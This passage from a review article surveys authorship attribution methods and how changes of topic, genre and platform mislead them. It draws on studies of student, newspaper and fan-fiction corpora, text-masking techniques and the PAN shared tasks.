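# Domain bias, generalisation and dataset diversity in authorship attribution

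## How authorship models work and how domain misleads them

Authorship attribution means inferring who wrote a text from the writing itself. Readers have long done this by intuition, mostly with literary works. Stylometry, which relies on counting features of the text, began in the nineteenth century. In 1963, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of small words such as articles and prepositions to study the disputed *Federalist Papers*, eighteenth-century essays on the American constitution. In *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, Nini (2023) calls this the field's most important breakthrough. Courts, literary historians and people who want to link anonymous online accounts now use methods descended from Mosteller and Wallace's.

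Authorship models work well under good conditions. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) cites one system that picked the right author out of 50 more than 90% of the time, given a few thousand words by each, and another that ranked the right blogger first among 100,000 about one time in five. But good conditions usually include a questioned text that resembles the texts an analyst compares it with. Accuracy can collapse when the subject, genre or decade changes, often because the model was relying on what each author wrote about.

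### Three tasks

Attribution in the narrow sense picks an author from a list. Suppose an unsigned note is found in the kitchen of a five-person office, and a colleague compares it with everyone's emails. If the writer must be one of the five, the problem is closed-set. If a visitor might have left the note, the problem is open-set, and the method must be able to return "none of these".

Verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. For example, a teacher who doubts that a pupil wrote an essay might compare it with the pupil's earlier ones.

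Retrieval starts with one author's text and ranks a large pool of candidates by their similarity to it. For example, a forum moderator who suspects that a banned user has returned under a new name might rank 50,000 current accounts by their similarity to the old posts, then read the top ten by hand. Terminology varies, and *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses "attribution" for a retrieval task.

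Most forensic cases, like the office note, involve few candidate authors. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) reports that there are usually fewer than a dozen, and in many cases two. The difficulty is that most suicide notes and threatening letters are well under 200 words long.

### From features to decisions

The oldest kind of evidence that still works is the function word: "the", "of", "and", "she", "would". Such words turn up in every text, so their rates are easy to estimate, and they seem to have little to do with subject matter. The standard way to compare them is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. For each of the N most frequent words, the analyst works out how many standard deviations a text's rate lies above or below the average of a reference collection (the z-score), and then averages the gaps between the two texts:

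$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|z_i(A)-z_i(B)|$$

Nini illustrates this with two words and invented numbers. "The" makes up 7% of text A and 3% of text B; "of" makes up 4% and 10%. Both words average 2% in the reference collection, with a standard deviation of 1 for "the" and 2 for "of". Text A therefore has z-scores of 5 and 1, and text B has 1 and 4. The gaps between them are 4 and 3, so Delta, their mean, is 3.5. Real applications use hundreds or thousands of words. For attribution, the analyst picks the candidate with the smallest Delta; for verification, the analyst sets a cut-off. A later variant treats each text's z-scores as a vector and measures the angle between two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It works better, which suggests that authors differ more in which words they overuse and underuse than in how strongly they do so.

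Character n-grams are cruder but often work better. With n = 3, "the cat" yields "the", "he ", "e c", " ca" and "cat". Counts of these fragments capture function words, verb endings, spelling habits and punctuation without requiring software to divide the text into words. They also capture subject matter. Wang gives the example of a writer whose available texts are all about theatre. The pair "th" is too common in that writer's profile, so a classifier will tend to attribute other texts about theatre, or theory, to that writer. Analysts usually give the counts to a classifier such as a support vector machine, which finds the weights that best separate the candidates' known texts. They can also build a small language model of each candidate's writing and choose the candidate whose model assigns the highest probability to the questioned text.

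Author embeddings replace the hand-made list of features with a neural network that turns a text into a vector. The network is trained on pairs of texts so that vectors for texts by the same author lie close together and vectors for texts by different authors lie far apart. It can then be used on authors who were not in the training data, either by applying a cut-off to the similarity of two vectors (verification) or by sorting texts by similarity (retrieval). Because nobody chooses what the vector records, it can include subject matter. If the different-author pairs come from unrelated conversations, the network can separate them by subject matter alone, and nothing in the training prevents this.

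Finally, a prompted language model reads the texts and answers in words. Its answers can depend heavily on the question. In a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Wang describes, instructions to attend to linguistic features raised one model's score from 36.67 to 86.67 out of 100 with ten candidates. With twenty candidates, that score fell to 62.50. That model is now old, but a newer one may still remember a text that appeared with its author's name in the training data.

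The rule that turns evidence into an answer can matter as much as the evidence. In the impostors method, the analyst tests whether two texts resemble each other more than they resemble a set of texts by other people. The subject matter of that set affects the decision, because two cooking blogs will look like one author's work when the other texts are football reports. In another study that Wang summarises, Kulumba and colleagues trained embedding models from the same starting network on the same data and changed only how the models compared texts. Recall within the top 20 results was 0.121 when the models averaged each text into a single vector and 0.497 when they kept its parts separate for the comparison.

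### Reading the scores

Suppose a verifier judges 200 pairs of texts, of which 100 are same-author pairs and 100 are different-author pairs. It answers "same author" for 80 of the same-author pairs and for 40 of the different-author pairs. Its *accuracy*, the share of right answers, is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its *precision* is 0.67, because 80 of its 120 "same author" answers are right, and its *recall* is 0.80, because it found 80 of the 100 same-author pairs. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. F1 can make a verifier look good even if it can't tell authors apart, since one that always answers "same author" would score 0.67 on these pairs with an accuracy of 50%.

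Both numbers depend on where the cut-off lies, but *AUC* does not. It is the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher score than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system can keep a good AUC in a new domain and still give mostly wrong answers, because all its scores have shifted to one side of the old cut-off. The *equal error rate*, where lower is better, is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of same-author pairs the system rejects equals the share of different-author pairs it accepts.

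Retrieval is usually measured by *Success@k*, the share of queries for which a text by the right author is among the top k results. Scores from tests of different sizes are not comparable, because the score expected by chance depends on the size of the pool. With one right answer in the pool, a random ranking has a Success@10 of 10% for 100 texts and 0.1% for 10,000. Accuracy in attribution also depends on the number of candidates. Wang cites a classical method whose accuracy fell from very close to 100% with two candidates to 46% with 10,000, without any change of domain.

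### What counts as a domain

A text's domain is the set of circumstances it comes from. Researchers have varied at least five of them.

*Topic* is what a text is about. *Genre* is the kind of text, such as an email or a review. Linguists also speak of *register*, the variety of language used in a particular situation and for a particular purpose, which in practice overlaps with genre. Genre and register affect grammar as well as vocabulary. For example, diaries usually use "I" and stories usually use the past tense, whoever writes them.

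*Platform and input mode* cover where and how someone writes. In one experiment in Wang's survey, 18 people supplied formal texts they had already written and then typed new essays into a browser. Of 15 common style features, 12 differed between the two sets, and the browser essays had shorter sentences and simpler words. A person's tweets from a phone also differ slightly from their tweets from a desktop computer.

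A writer's style changes over *time*. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, a classifier's average confidence that two works by the same novelist shared an author fell from 0.949 when the works appeared within a year of each other to 0.811 when they appeared fifteen years apart.

*Language* is the most drastic change, since the texts may share hardly any words. For six authors whose works existed in English and Spanish, classifiers trained and tested in the same language were right 93% to 95% of the time. When researchers trained on one language and tested on the other, with machine translation in between, accuracy was still 88% with word sequences but only 69% with character n-grams. Character n-grams are among the better features when only the topic changes, so any claim that a feature is robust should specify the kind of change.

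Outside the laboratory, these circumstances change together. A writer who moves from a newspaper column to a social network changes genre, input mode and text length at once, and probably topic too. If accuracy drops between the two platforms, an analyst cannot tell from the drop alone which change caused it.

"Domain shift" also covers two different situations. In the first, the training and test data differ in domain, as when a company trains a verifier on fan fiction and runs it on business emails. Each pair it compares consists of two emails, so the author's habits don't have to carry over between domains. Errors arise because the model learned which features separate writers of fan fiction, and its cut-off suits their scores. In the second, the two texts being compared differ in domain, as when an investigator has a suspect's emails and an anonymous forum post. This problem stays hard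 even for a model trained on thousands of such mixed pairs, because one person's email and forum post may differ more than two people's emails do. The typical mistakes are to reject a true match across domains and to accept a false one within a domain.

In verification and retrieval, it matters a great deal whether the domain changes between training and test or between the texts being compared. If a verifier trained on fan fiction does well on pairs of emails, what it learned transfers to a new kind of text, but it may still be unable to match an email to a forum post. In closed-set attribution the distinction disappears, because the candidates' known writings are the training data.

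### The shortcut in numbers

A model meant to learn style may learn topic instead, because topic can predict the author better in the training data. A cue is a shortcut if it predicts the author in one dataset only because author and domain are correlated there.

In a simple example, author A writes about sport 90% of the time and politics the rest, while author B does the reverse. One style cue, such as a preference for "but" over "however", points to the right author 75% of the time whatever the topic. A naive Bayes classifier starts from even odds and multiplies in the odds from each cue as if the cues were independent. A text about sport gives odds of 9:1 for A, since A writes nine sport texts for each one by B. If the style cue points to B, it gives odds of 3:1 for B, so the combined odds are 9:3, or 3:1 for A. The topic cue outweighs the style cue whenever the two conflict, so the classifier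 gives the same answers as it would from topic alone.

If authors A and B keep to their usual topics as often as they did in the training texts, a classifier that follows topic is right on 90% of new texts, because 90% of them are on their author's usual topic. If A and B swap topics, it is right only 10% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that uses only the style cue is right 75% of the time in both cases. Anyone who compares the two only on texts that match the training data will therefore choose the topic classifier, even though it fails when the authors change topics.

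More evidence of style helps the classifier to a limited extent. If it has three independent style cues, each right 75% of the time, style outweighs topic only when all three agree, giving odds of 27:1 compared with 9:1 for topic.

| Test texts on their author's usual topic | Topic and one style cue | One style cue alone | Topic and three style cues | Three style cues alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
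| 90%, as in training | 90% | 75% | 92.8% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 70.3% | 84.4% |
| 10%, topics reversed | 10% | 75% | 47.8% | 84.4% |

The third model does slightly worse than chance when the topics reverse, even though it has plenty of usable style evidence. Its 92.8% score on matched data does not reveal this failure.

The problem is worse in verification. Two texts by the same author share a topic 82% of the time, while one text from each author share a topic 18% of the time. A verifier that checks only whether the topics match is therefore right on 82% of a balanced set of pairs. A verifier that uses the style cue is right on only 62.5%, because it now depends on the cue in two texts instead of one. A tester can remove the topic shortcut by choosing different-author pairs on the same topic, known as hard negatives, and same-author pairs on different topics. The topic-matching verifier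 is wrong on all of these pairs.

In real collections, author and topic are often tied together. Wang regards such corpora as the norm and repeats an example from Altakrori and colleagues of a film reviewer who only writes about action films. In one experiment that swapped the domains of a fixed set of authors, the score of a classifier using character trigrams fell from 100% to 44.6%.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, built a version of the problem with an adjustable shortcut. Their texts are English translations of the Bible, which say the same things in different styles, and the task is to name the translation. They measure how much content the styles share with

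$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the style label and I(C;S) is the part of it that disappears once one knows which passage the text renders. At α = 0 each translation supplies different passages, so the passage gives the answer away. At α = 1 all translations supply the same passages, and content is useless. (If topic takes the place of the passage, authors A and B sit at about 0.47.)

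With two translations, a RoBERTa classifier (a neural language model from 2019) trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data at α = 0 and 55.3% at α = 1, where guessing gives 50%. One trained at α = 1 scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. The classifier that was better at recognising style therefore scored about eight points lower on the contaminated test, much as the style-only classifier did with A and B. Adding a little shared content did not fix the problem, as training at α = 0.2 gave 94.7% on matched data and 65.4% without the shortcut. Liu and colleagues also found that a simple probe of the network could match a passage to its counterpart in another translation more than 70% of the time after training at α = 0, but less than 10% of the time after training at α = 1. The labels are translations rather than authors, and overlap means identical passages rather than similar subjects,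 so the exact percentages will not carry over to emails or blogs. The experiment does show that the same network, given the same kind of text, will learn content or style depending on which of them is useful for classifying the training data.

### A personal style, or a habitual register?

Authorship attribution assumes that a text has a style separate from its topic, and that this style belongs to the writer. Linguists disagree about the second assumption.

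The traditional view is that everybody has an idiolect, a personal version of their language. Coulthard bases forensic work on this view and locates the idiolect in the combinations of words people choose. His best-known illustration is the Unabomber, who posted bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995 and then had a 35,000-word manifesto published. FBI analysts found that the manifesto shared many words and phrases with a 300-word article by the suspect. A linguist for the defence objected that twelve of these, among them "clearly", "moreover" and "propaganda", would turn up in any text that argues a case. The FBI searched the internet of the time and found about 3 million documents with at least one of the twelve. Only 69 contained all twelve, and every one was a copy of the manifesto. The count is striking, but a 35,000-word text has far more room for any twelve items than an ordinary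 web page, and the suspect's article was on the same topic as the manifesto.

Coulthard calls the "linguistic fingerprint" an unhelpful metaphor, because a fingerprint contains everything needed to identify its owner, while even a very large sample of writing contains only part of an idiolect. Other linguists have gone further and complained that the notion is too abstract to be of practical use, as Wright records in *Stylistics versus Statistics*.

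Nini tries to make the idea of an idiolect concrete. He proposes that people store language in ready-made chunks, and that a person's grammar at a given time is the set of chunks they can produce automatically. No two people have the same set, and each person's set changes over the years. An idiolect is therefore a series of grammars, and the comparison to a fingerprint holds only within a limited period. This would explain why function words help identify authors. A person who writes "help to carry" and "try to find" will use "to" more often than one who writes "help carry" and "try and find", so function word counts roughly reflect the chunks a person uses.

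If so, methods that use grammatical chunks directly should do at least as well as word counts. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) proposes a verification method of this kind. Wang reports that it came first on 7 of 12 test collections and improved on all 12 when grammatical labels replaced selected content words. This is respectable support, though other methods did better on five collections.

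Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, accepts that the methods work but disputes the explanation of why. Sociolinguists who study dialect count a form against its alternatives, such as "isn't" against "aint". Coulthard did the same with text messages from a missing teenager's phone, and showed that they fitted her adult lover's habits better than hers. But "the" and "of" have no alternatives, so their raw rates cannot be evidence of a personal dialect in that sense. Register does affect these rates, and Grieve claims that "all authors use slightly different registers of the same language", even when they write in the same situation.

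His test compares 130 articles each by two columnists, William Hague and Charles Moore, who are of similar age and background and wrote political opinion for the same newspaper. An analysis of 50 function words put 94.6% of Hague's articles on one side of its main dimension and 91.5% of Moore's on the other. A separate analysis used 66 grammatical features that linguists use to compare registers, and it separated the two men slightly better. The two dimensions correlated at −0.90 across the articles (the sign only reflects the direction of each scale). The register analysis is also easy to interpret. Moore tells stories, with past tenses and "he" and "she", while Hague sets out arguments, with abstract nouns and "will". Some of the agreement between the analyses is expected, since both feature sets include pronouns and "to". Even so, the results make it hard to treat function words as neutral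 filler.

Gracheva (2023) also gives this view some support, finding that register strongly predicts how texts vary, while age and gender do not predict variation within a register. But other studies hold the situation fixed and still find differences between individuals. Wang cites one in which 18 people summarised the same source text twice, thirty days apart. Each person's two summaries shared at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in nobody else's. The difference between storytelling and argument does not obviously explain this result.

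The two views lead to different predictions when a writer changes genre. If a model detects Moore's habit of telling stories in columns, it may fail to recognise him in a parliamentary speech or a business letter. If it detects his grammar, some of the evidence should remain in the new genre. Grieve's data cannot settle this, because both men appear in only one genre, and he calls for studies of individuals across registers. *Progress Through Regression*, a study of French classical theatre, suggests that the answer may differ from one writer to the next. Thomas Corneille used some very frequent function words differently in his tragedies and his comedies, but his brother Pierre did not. On that evidence, an analyst cannot remove the effect of genre by deleting the same words from every writer's texts.

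## Controlled experiments with the same writers on new topics and in new genres

To isolate the effect of topic or genre, an experimenter needs texts by the same people on several topics or in several genres, with everything else held constant. Such collections are rare and small. Wang describes a 2007 study in which Mikros and Argiri compared two Greek newspaper writers who both covered culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied with the topic, and the writer with the longer sentences on culture had the shorter ones on politics. When they kept only 22 topic-neutral measures, a classifier's accuracy at telling culture from politics fell from 79.5% to 49%, no better than guessing, but its accuracy at naming the author fell only from 96% to 93%. This is encouraging, but Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, doubt that two authors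 and two topics can support a general conclusion.

### Twenty-one students, six genres, six topics

For *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples* (2009), Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin asked American undergraduates for their views on the Catholic Church, gay marriage, the Iraq war, marijuana, privacy and sex discrimination. Twenty-one students covered every topic in all six genres: emails, essays, blogs, online chat, interviews and group discussions. The researchers transcribed the speech, and each of these students produced about 22,000 words in total. Later researchers call this collection the CMCC corpus.

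To test new topics, Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues combined everything a student had produced on one topic, in all six genres, into a single document. They trained a support vector machine on five topics and used it to identify the writers of the documents on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. It was right for 94% of the 126 documents, compared with about 5% for guessing. To test new genres, they combined each student's work on all the topics into one document per genre and held out one genre at a time. Accuracy was 82%, again on 126 documents.

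Changing the genre reduced accuracy more than changing the topic, but both figures make the method look better than it is. The test documents were about 3,600 words long, and in the topic test each one contained all six genres, so the classifier could match a student's chat with earlier chat and essays with earlier essays. Sapkota and colleagues point out that real questioned texts are not like this. Both figures also come from the best-performing feature set, which combined 659 stop words (mostly function words) with 88 measures from a program that counts words in categories such as negation and emotion. With a shorter word list in place of the 659, the scores were 87% and 75%.

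Adding the words "catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school" to that shorter list lowered average accuracy on new topics from 87% to 65%, and accuracy on the marijuana documents from 95% to 29%. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues attribute the drop to features that are almost always zero in the training texts but common in the test texts. If one student mentions marijuana while discussing privacy, the classifier learns to associate the word with that student and then attributes other people's texts about marijuana to them. Removing only "marijuana" brought accuracy on that topic back up to 90%.

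In the genre test, where every topic appears in both training and test, the same five words did not lower accuracy on average. They raised accuracy on emails from 67% to 95% when the training set consisted of chat, discussions, essays and interviews, but lowered it from 71% to 52% when blogs replaced chat.

How much accuracy fell in a new genre also depended on which genres were involved. Training on blogs alone gave 76% accuracy on emails, while training on interviews alone gave chance-level accuracy on every other genre. These single-genre classifiers had only one training document per student, so low scores are unsurprising. The largest gap was between speech and writing. Even training on all four written genres gave at most 29% accuracy on interviews and 23% on discussions. Accuracy on chat was 19% after training on blogs, emails and essays, but rose to 67% when the training set also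 included the two spoken genres, perhaps because chat, like conversation, happens in real time.

Other studies of writers who worked in two forms also found that accuracy fell between forms, but by very different amounts. Wang cites a 2012 study by Kestemont and colleagues of five English authors who wrote both prose and plays. The study's verification method was right on 96% of pairs within prose, 84% within plays and 77% across the two. The plays were already harder on their own, so much of the gap between 96% and 77% cannot come from crossing genres. The drop was far larger for nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers that worked well within either variety were close to chance when trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones.

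### One other topic or several

Sapkota and colleagues returned to the CMCC corpus in 2014 with a harder test. They kept the genres separate and cut each text into five pieces of about 120 words. For each test topic, they trained the classifier on pieces about the same topic, one other topic, or all five other topics. With character trigrams as features, accuracy was as follows.

| Genre | Same topic | One other topic | Five other topics |
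|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 39.2% | 27.6% | 57.5% |
| Essays | 30.9% | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 14.5% | 36.5% |
| Interviews | 57.0% | 25.5% | 56.4% |
| Blogs | 25.4% | 12.0% | 33.4% |
| Discussions | 40.7% | 25.3% | 49.9% |

Moving to one other topic lowered scores by 10 to 32 points, but topic is probably not the only reason. Each student wrote just one text per topic and genre, so the same-topic training pieces came from the same text as the test piece. The training and test pieces therefore shared an occasion and a line of argument as well as a subject.

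Training on five other topics recovered almost all of the loss for interviews and more than all of it in the other genres, but it also used five times as much text. To separate variety from quantity, Sapkota and colleagues fixed the training set at four pieces per student and took them either from one topic or from four. Four topics did better in all 24 comparisons (six genres and four kinds of feature), usually by one or two points. The largest gain was for character trigrams on interviews, from 18.8% to 26.4%. In the table, where the amount of text also increases, the gain on interviews is 31 points.

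Variety helps, but most of the improvement came from having more text. The small gains from variety may not be due to topic alone, since four pieces on four topics also come from four separate texts. Gains of about a point are also weak evidence, because the one-topic scores for essays, emails and blogs are higher in the four-piece test than in the table, even though the classifiers had slightly less to learn from.

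Wang warns against counting studies of this corpus as independent replications. The 2009 and 2014 experiments and a later, often-cited study of masking all use the same 21 undergraduates. If these students were unusually easy or hard to tell apart, the results of all three studies would be biased in the same direction.

### Newspaper columnists and text distortion

In *On the Robustness of Authorship Attribution Based on Character N-gram Features*, Stamatatos (2013) assembled a second corpus from professional writing. It consists of opinion articles that 13 writers published in *The Guardian* between 1999 and 2009 under Politics, Society, World or UK, plus book reviews by 12 of them. Stamatatos left out articles filed under more than one main subject. The same newspaper edited all the texts, so house style is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

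Stamatatos found that character n-grams held up better than a few dozen function words, both on new topics and in the switch between opinion articles and reviews, even though character n-grams pick up subject matter. Character trigrams did worse across the two genres than across topics. Sapkota and colleagues ran their three training conditions on the four opinion topics, again with short pieces of text.

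| Features | Same topic | One other topic | Three other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 64.0% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Stop words | 45.0% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| 13 style measures, such as punctuation marks per sentence | 32.9% | 27.5% | 32.2% |
| Character trigrams | 75.1% | 45.9% | 64.5% |

Content words lost two thirds of their accuracy when the topic changed. Character trigrams lost 29 points but were still the most accurate feature. The 13 style measures lost only five points, but their accuracy was low to begin with, so their stability across topics did not make them useful for identifying authors.

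The size of the trigrams' loss suggests removing the topic from the text before counting anything. Stamatatos proposed a way to do this in 2017 and called it text distortion; others call it masking. The analyst starts with a list of the most frequent words in the language, taken from an outside source such as the British National Corpus. Words on the list stay as they are. In every other word, an asterisk replaces each letter, and a # replaces each digit. Spaces and punctuation stay put. A variant uses one asterisk for the whole word. With a list of about 200 words, a sentence might change like this:

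```
Original:                 The minister said that the marijuana bill, however popular, would fail.
One asterisk per letter:  The ******** said that the ********* ****, however *******, would ****.
One asterisk per word:    The * said that the * *, however *, would *.
```

The analyst then counts n-grams in the distorted text as usual. The fragments of "marijuana" are gone, but "said that" and the comma before "however" still count as evidence, as do word lengths in the per-letter version. The length of the list of unmasked words is a compromise, because a very short list keeps only the most common function words and a very long one also keeps words that reveal the topic. Researchers have since used similar masking to train neural networks.

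Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, tried distortion on a cleaner version of the *Guardian* corpus. The usual version contained bits of web-page code, articles filed under the wrong topic and articles by people other than the corpus's 13 writers. Their replacement has 508 articles, about ten per writer on each topic. On new topics, distortion raised the accuracy of character n-grams from 77.3% to 80.9%, but that of word n-grams only from 77.7% to 77.9%.

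Distortion seems to do little harm when the topic stays the same. In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) tested it on pairs of fan-fiction writers who had written equal amounts about the same two subjects. A support vector machine scored 96.8% on the original text, 96.7% on text distorted with one asterisk per letter and 97.3% with one per word.

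### Correcting for topic with a normalisation corpus

In 2020, Barlas and Stamatatos corrected the scores instead of altering the text. Their method gives each candidate author a language model, built on a shared pretrained network, and compares the models by their *perplexity* on the questioned text. Perplexity is low when a model predicts the text well. But a model of someone who writes about politics will predict most political articles fairly well, whoever wrote them.

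Suppose candidate A writes about politics, candidate B writes about social questions, and the questioned article is about politics. A's model has a perplexity of 40 on the article and B's has 44, so A looks like the author. The analyst then runs both models on a set of other political articles, the *normalisation corpus*, where A's model averages 35 and B's averages 50. The questioned article's perplexity is therefore above average for A's model and below average for B's, so the corrected scores point to B.

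The correction depends on a normalisation corpus that resembles the questioned text, because a general collection would not show how much A's model gains from politics. Altakrori and colleagues compared two choices of corpus on the *Guardian* articles. On new topics, models based on RoBERTa scored 70.8% when the corpus was the candidates' training articles and 75.8% when it was the test articles without their author labels. For models based on BERT, a slightly older network, the scores were 67.3% and 71.1%. Altakrori and colleagues point out that an investigator usually has only one questioned document, but an investigator could often collect other people's writing on the same subject instead.

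*Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* (2025) still uses the basic approach and adds a score for each word of the questioned text, so that an analyst can see which words suggest which author.

### Swapping the domains

Unlike these tests, one by Bischoff and colleagues was designed so that relying on topic would lead to the wrong author. They used fan fiction, in which amateur writers reuse the characters and setting of an existing work such as *Harry Potter*. They treated that work, called the story's *fandom*, as the domain, and looked for pairs of authors who had both written at length in the same two fandoms.

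Two authors, C and D, have each written in two fandoms, R and S. The classifier trains on 200 pieces of 500 words by each author (about a book's worth of text per author), with all of C's pieces from R and all of D's from S. The normal test uses new pieces with the same pairing, while the swapped test uses C's pieces from S and D's from R. A classifier that relied on the fandom alone would score 100% on the normal test and 0% on the swapped one.

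Bischoff and colleagues repeated this with at least ten sets of authors and fandoms. They also ran a version with a few reversed examples, giving each author 600 training pieces in one fandom and ten in the other. In another experiment, both authors had equal amounts of training text in two fandoms, and the test pieces came from a third.

| Classifier (character trigrams) | Normal test | Swapped test | Swapped test, with ten reversed pieces per author | New fandom after balanced training |
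|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | 51.5% | 91.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.9% | 67.4% | 83.9% | 92.6% |
| The same, one asterisk per letter | 97.2% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| The same, one asterisk per word | 97.4% | 89.2% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Naive Bayes went from a perfect score to slightly worse than a coin toss. The support vector machine used the same trigrams and lost much less, so the features alone don't explain the drop. The name "Harry" contains the trigrams "Har", "arr" and "rry". Naive Bayes treats these as independent, so it counts one clue about the fandom three times.

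Adding the reversed pieces left naive Bayes's score almost unchanged but raised the support vector machine's by more than 16 points. Some of that gain may be due to the larger training set. Distortion alone helped more, raising the swapped score to about 90%. Combining it with the reversed pieces raised the score to about 94%, within four points of the same classifier's score on the normal test. When Bischoff and colleagues used milder distortion, keeping the first and last letters of the masked words or their last two letters, the swapped score without reversed pieces was 67% to 69%, about the same as with no distortion.

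They also trained a neural network to separate author from fandom. One part of the network turns a text into a vector, a second predicts the author from the vector, and a third predicts the fandom. Training adjusts the vector to make the author prediction better and the fandom prediction worse. This requires some reversed examples, because otherwise author and fandom are the same label. The better of two versions scored 86.9% on the swapped test, below the distorted trigrams.

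Bischoff and colleagues attribute the gap between scores on the normal and swapped tests to the domain. This is a little too strict, since some of the gap may come from people writing differently in different fandoms rather than from a flaw in the classifier. But the test on a third fandom supports their main point. Even naive Bayes scored 91.7% there, so an unfamiliar domain did little damage when both authors had written in the same mix of domains in the training data. Scores collapsed when each author had a separate domain in the training data and the two domains were swapped in the test.

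### Separating topic errors from other errors

With two authors, a classifier that gets a swapped text wrong always attributes it to the person who wrote about that topic in training, so it is impossible to tell whether the topic caused the mistake. Altakrori and colleagues solved this by using more authors. Their topic confusion task splits 12 of the *Guardian* writers into two groups of six. In the training texts, group 1 writes about one topic, such as politics, and group 2 writes about another, such as society. In the test texts, the groups swap topics. The remaining two topics are used for tuning, and the classifier gets no information about the groups.

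Suppose someone in group 1 writes an article about society, and the classifier attributes it to someone else. If it picks another member of group 1, which Altakrori and colleagues call a same-group error, topic is a poor explanation because that person's training articles were about politics. If it picks a member of group 2, which they call a cross-group error, topic is a likely cause because that group's training articles were all about society.

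But not every cross-group error is due to topic. Each article has five wrong candidates in its author's group and six in the other. If topic made no difference and errors were spread evenly across all eleven, there would be 1.2 cross-group errors for each same-group error. The last column of the table uses this ratio as a rough baseline. The other figures are averages over 100 random arrangements of topics and authors.

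| Features | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group errors expected without a topic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 style measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 13.8% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 8.2% |
| Character n-grams after distortion | 79.5% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 9.5% |
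| Distorted word n-grams, style measures and part-of-speech n-grams | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| One BERT model per author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

The style measures and the word n-grams have equally mediocre accuracy. But the style measures make only a few more cross-group errors than the baseline predicts, so their main weakness is that they carry too little information about the author. Word n-grams rarely confuse two members of the same group, but they assign almost 30% of articles to the wrong group. As intended, distorting the text cuts the cross-group errors of character n-grams by nine points and leaves their same-group errors unchanged. The best result came from combining distorted text with features that describe grammar, such as part-of-speech n-grams, which count sequences of labels like "article, adjective, noun".

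An ordinary cross-topic test can miss this kind of weakness. In such a test, all the candidates' training articles are on one topic and the test articles are on another, so topic doesn't bias the attribution towards any candidate. In that setting, the BERT models, with the unlabelled test articles as their normalisation corpus, scored 71.1%, and part-of-speech n-grams scored 71.0%. In the topic confusion task, the BERT models scored 52.1% and the n-grams scored 72.0%.

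## The PAN fan-fiction tasks of 2018 to 2021 and the topic leakage found in them

The experiments with students and newspaper columnists controlled topic well but covered few writers. Tests with thousands of writers came from PAN, a workshop series on text forensics and stylometry that began in 2007. PAN runs shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers publish a problem and some training data, research teams build systems, and the organisers score every system on the same hidden test set. It had run 51 of them by 2021, according to *Overview of PAN 2021* (Bevendorff, Chulvi and colleagues, 2021). Teams upload their software to a platform called TIRA, which runs it on the hidden texts, so nobody can tune a system to the test. TIRA's hardware was modest, and some teams in 2019 said that it had discouraged them from using more demanding neural methods.

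Between 2018 and 2021, all of PAN's attribution and verification tasks used fan fiction. It is plentiful, and every story is labelled with its fandom. Many fans write in more than one fandom, so the organisers could find texts by the same person with different characters and settings. Nobody edits the stories professionally, which should leave the author's habits intact. But fans borrow style as well as characters from the original, and the organisers describe a fandom as roughly "a mixture of topic and literary genre". A change of fandom therefore changes more than the topic, though much less than a switch from stories to emails would.

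### Attribution in 2018 and 2019

PAN's *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2018* describes a closed-set task in English, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. Each problem had up to 20 candidate authors, the same number of known stories by each, and questioned stories of 500 to 1,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). In each problem, the questioned stories all came from one fandom and the known stories came from others. The test problems used new candidates, so teams could not fit their systems to particular people. The winning system combined several classifiers, each using a different representation of the text.

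This split rule removes the simplest shortcut, because the fandom of a questioned story is the same whoever wrote it. It may leave a weaker one, because different candidates' known stories could come from different fandoms. If the questioned stories were about Batman, a candidate who had written about Superman could look like the author of all of them.

The 2019 task kept the fandom rule but made the candidate set open, as Kestemont, Stamatatos and colleagues report in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution Task at PAN 2019* (2019). It dropped Polish and had five test problems in each of the other four languages. Every problem had nine candidates with seven known stories each, and half of the questioned stories were by people other than the candidates. The organisers also supplied 5,000 stories per language by other writers for teams that wanted to use the impostors method.

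The measure was macro-F1, which is the F1 score for each candidate averaged over the candidates, so an author of two questioned stories counts as much as an author of fifty. There were three baselines:

- A support vector machine using character trigrams, which named nobody if its two top candidates had probabilities within 0.1 of each other, scored 0.545.
- A compression method, which serves as a simple language model of each candidate's writing, scored 0.533.
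- The impostors method scored 0.395.

Eleven of the 12 submitted systems beat all three. The winner, by Muttenthaler and colleagues, scored 0.690. A plain majority vote over all the submissions scored 0.686, higher than every system except the winner.

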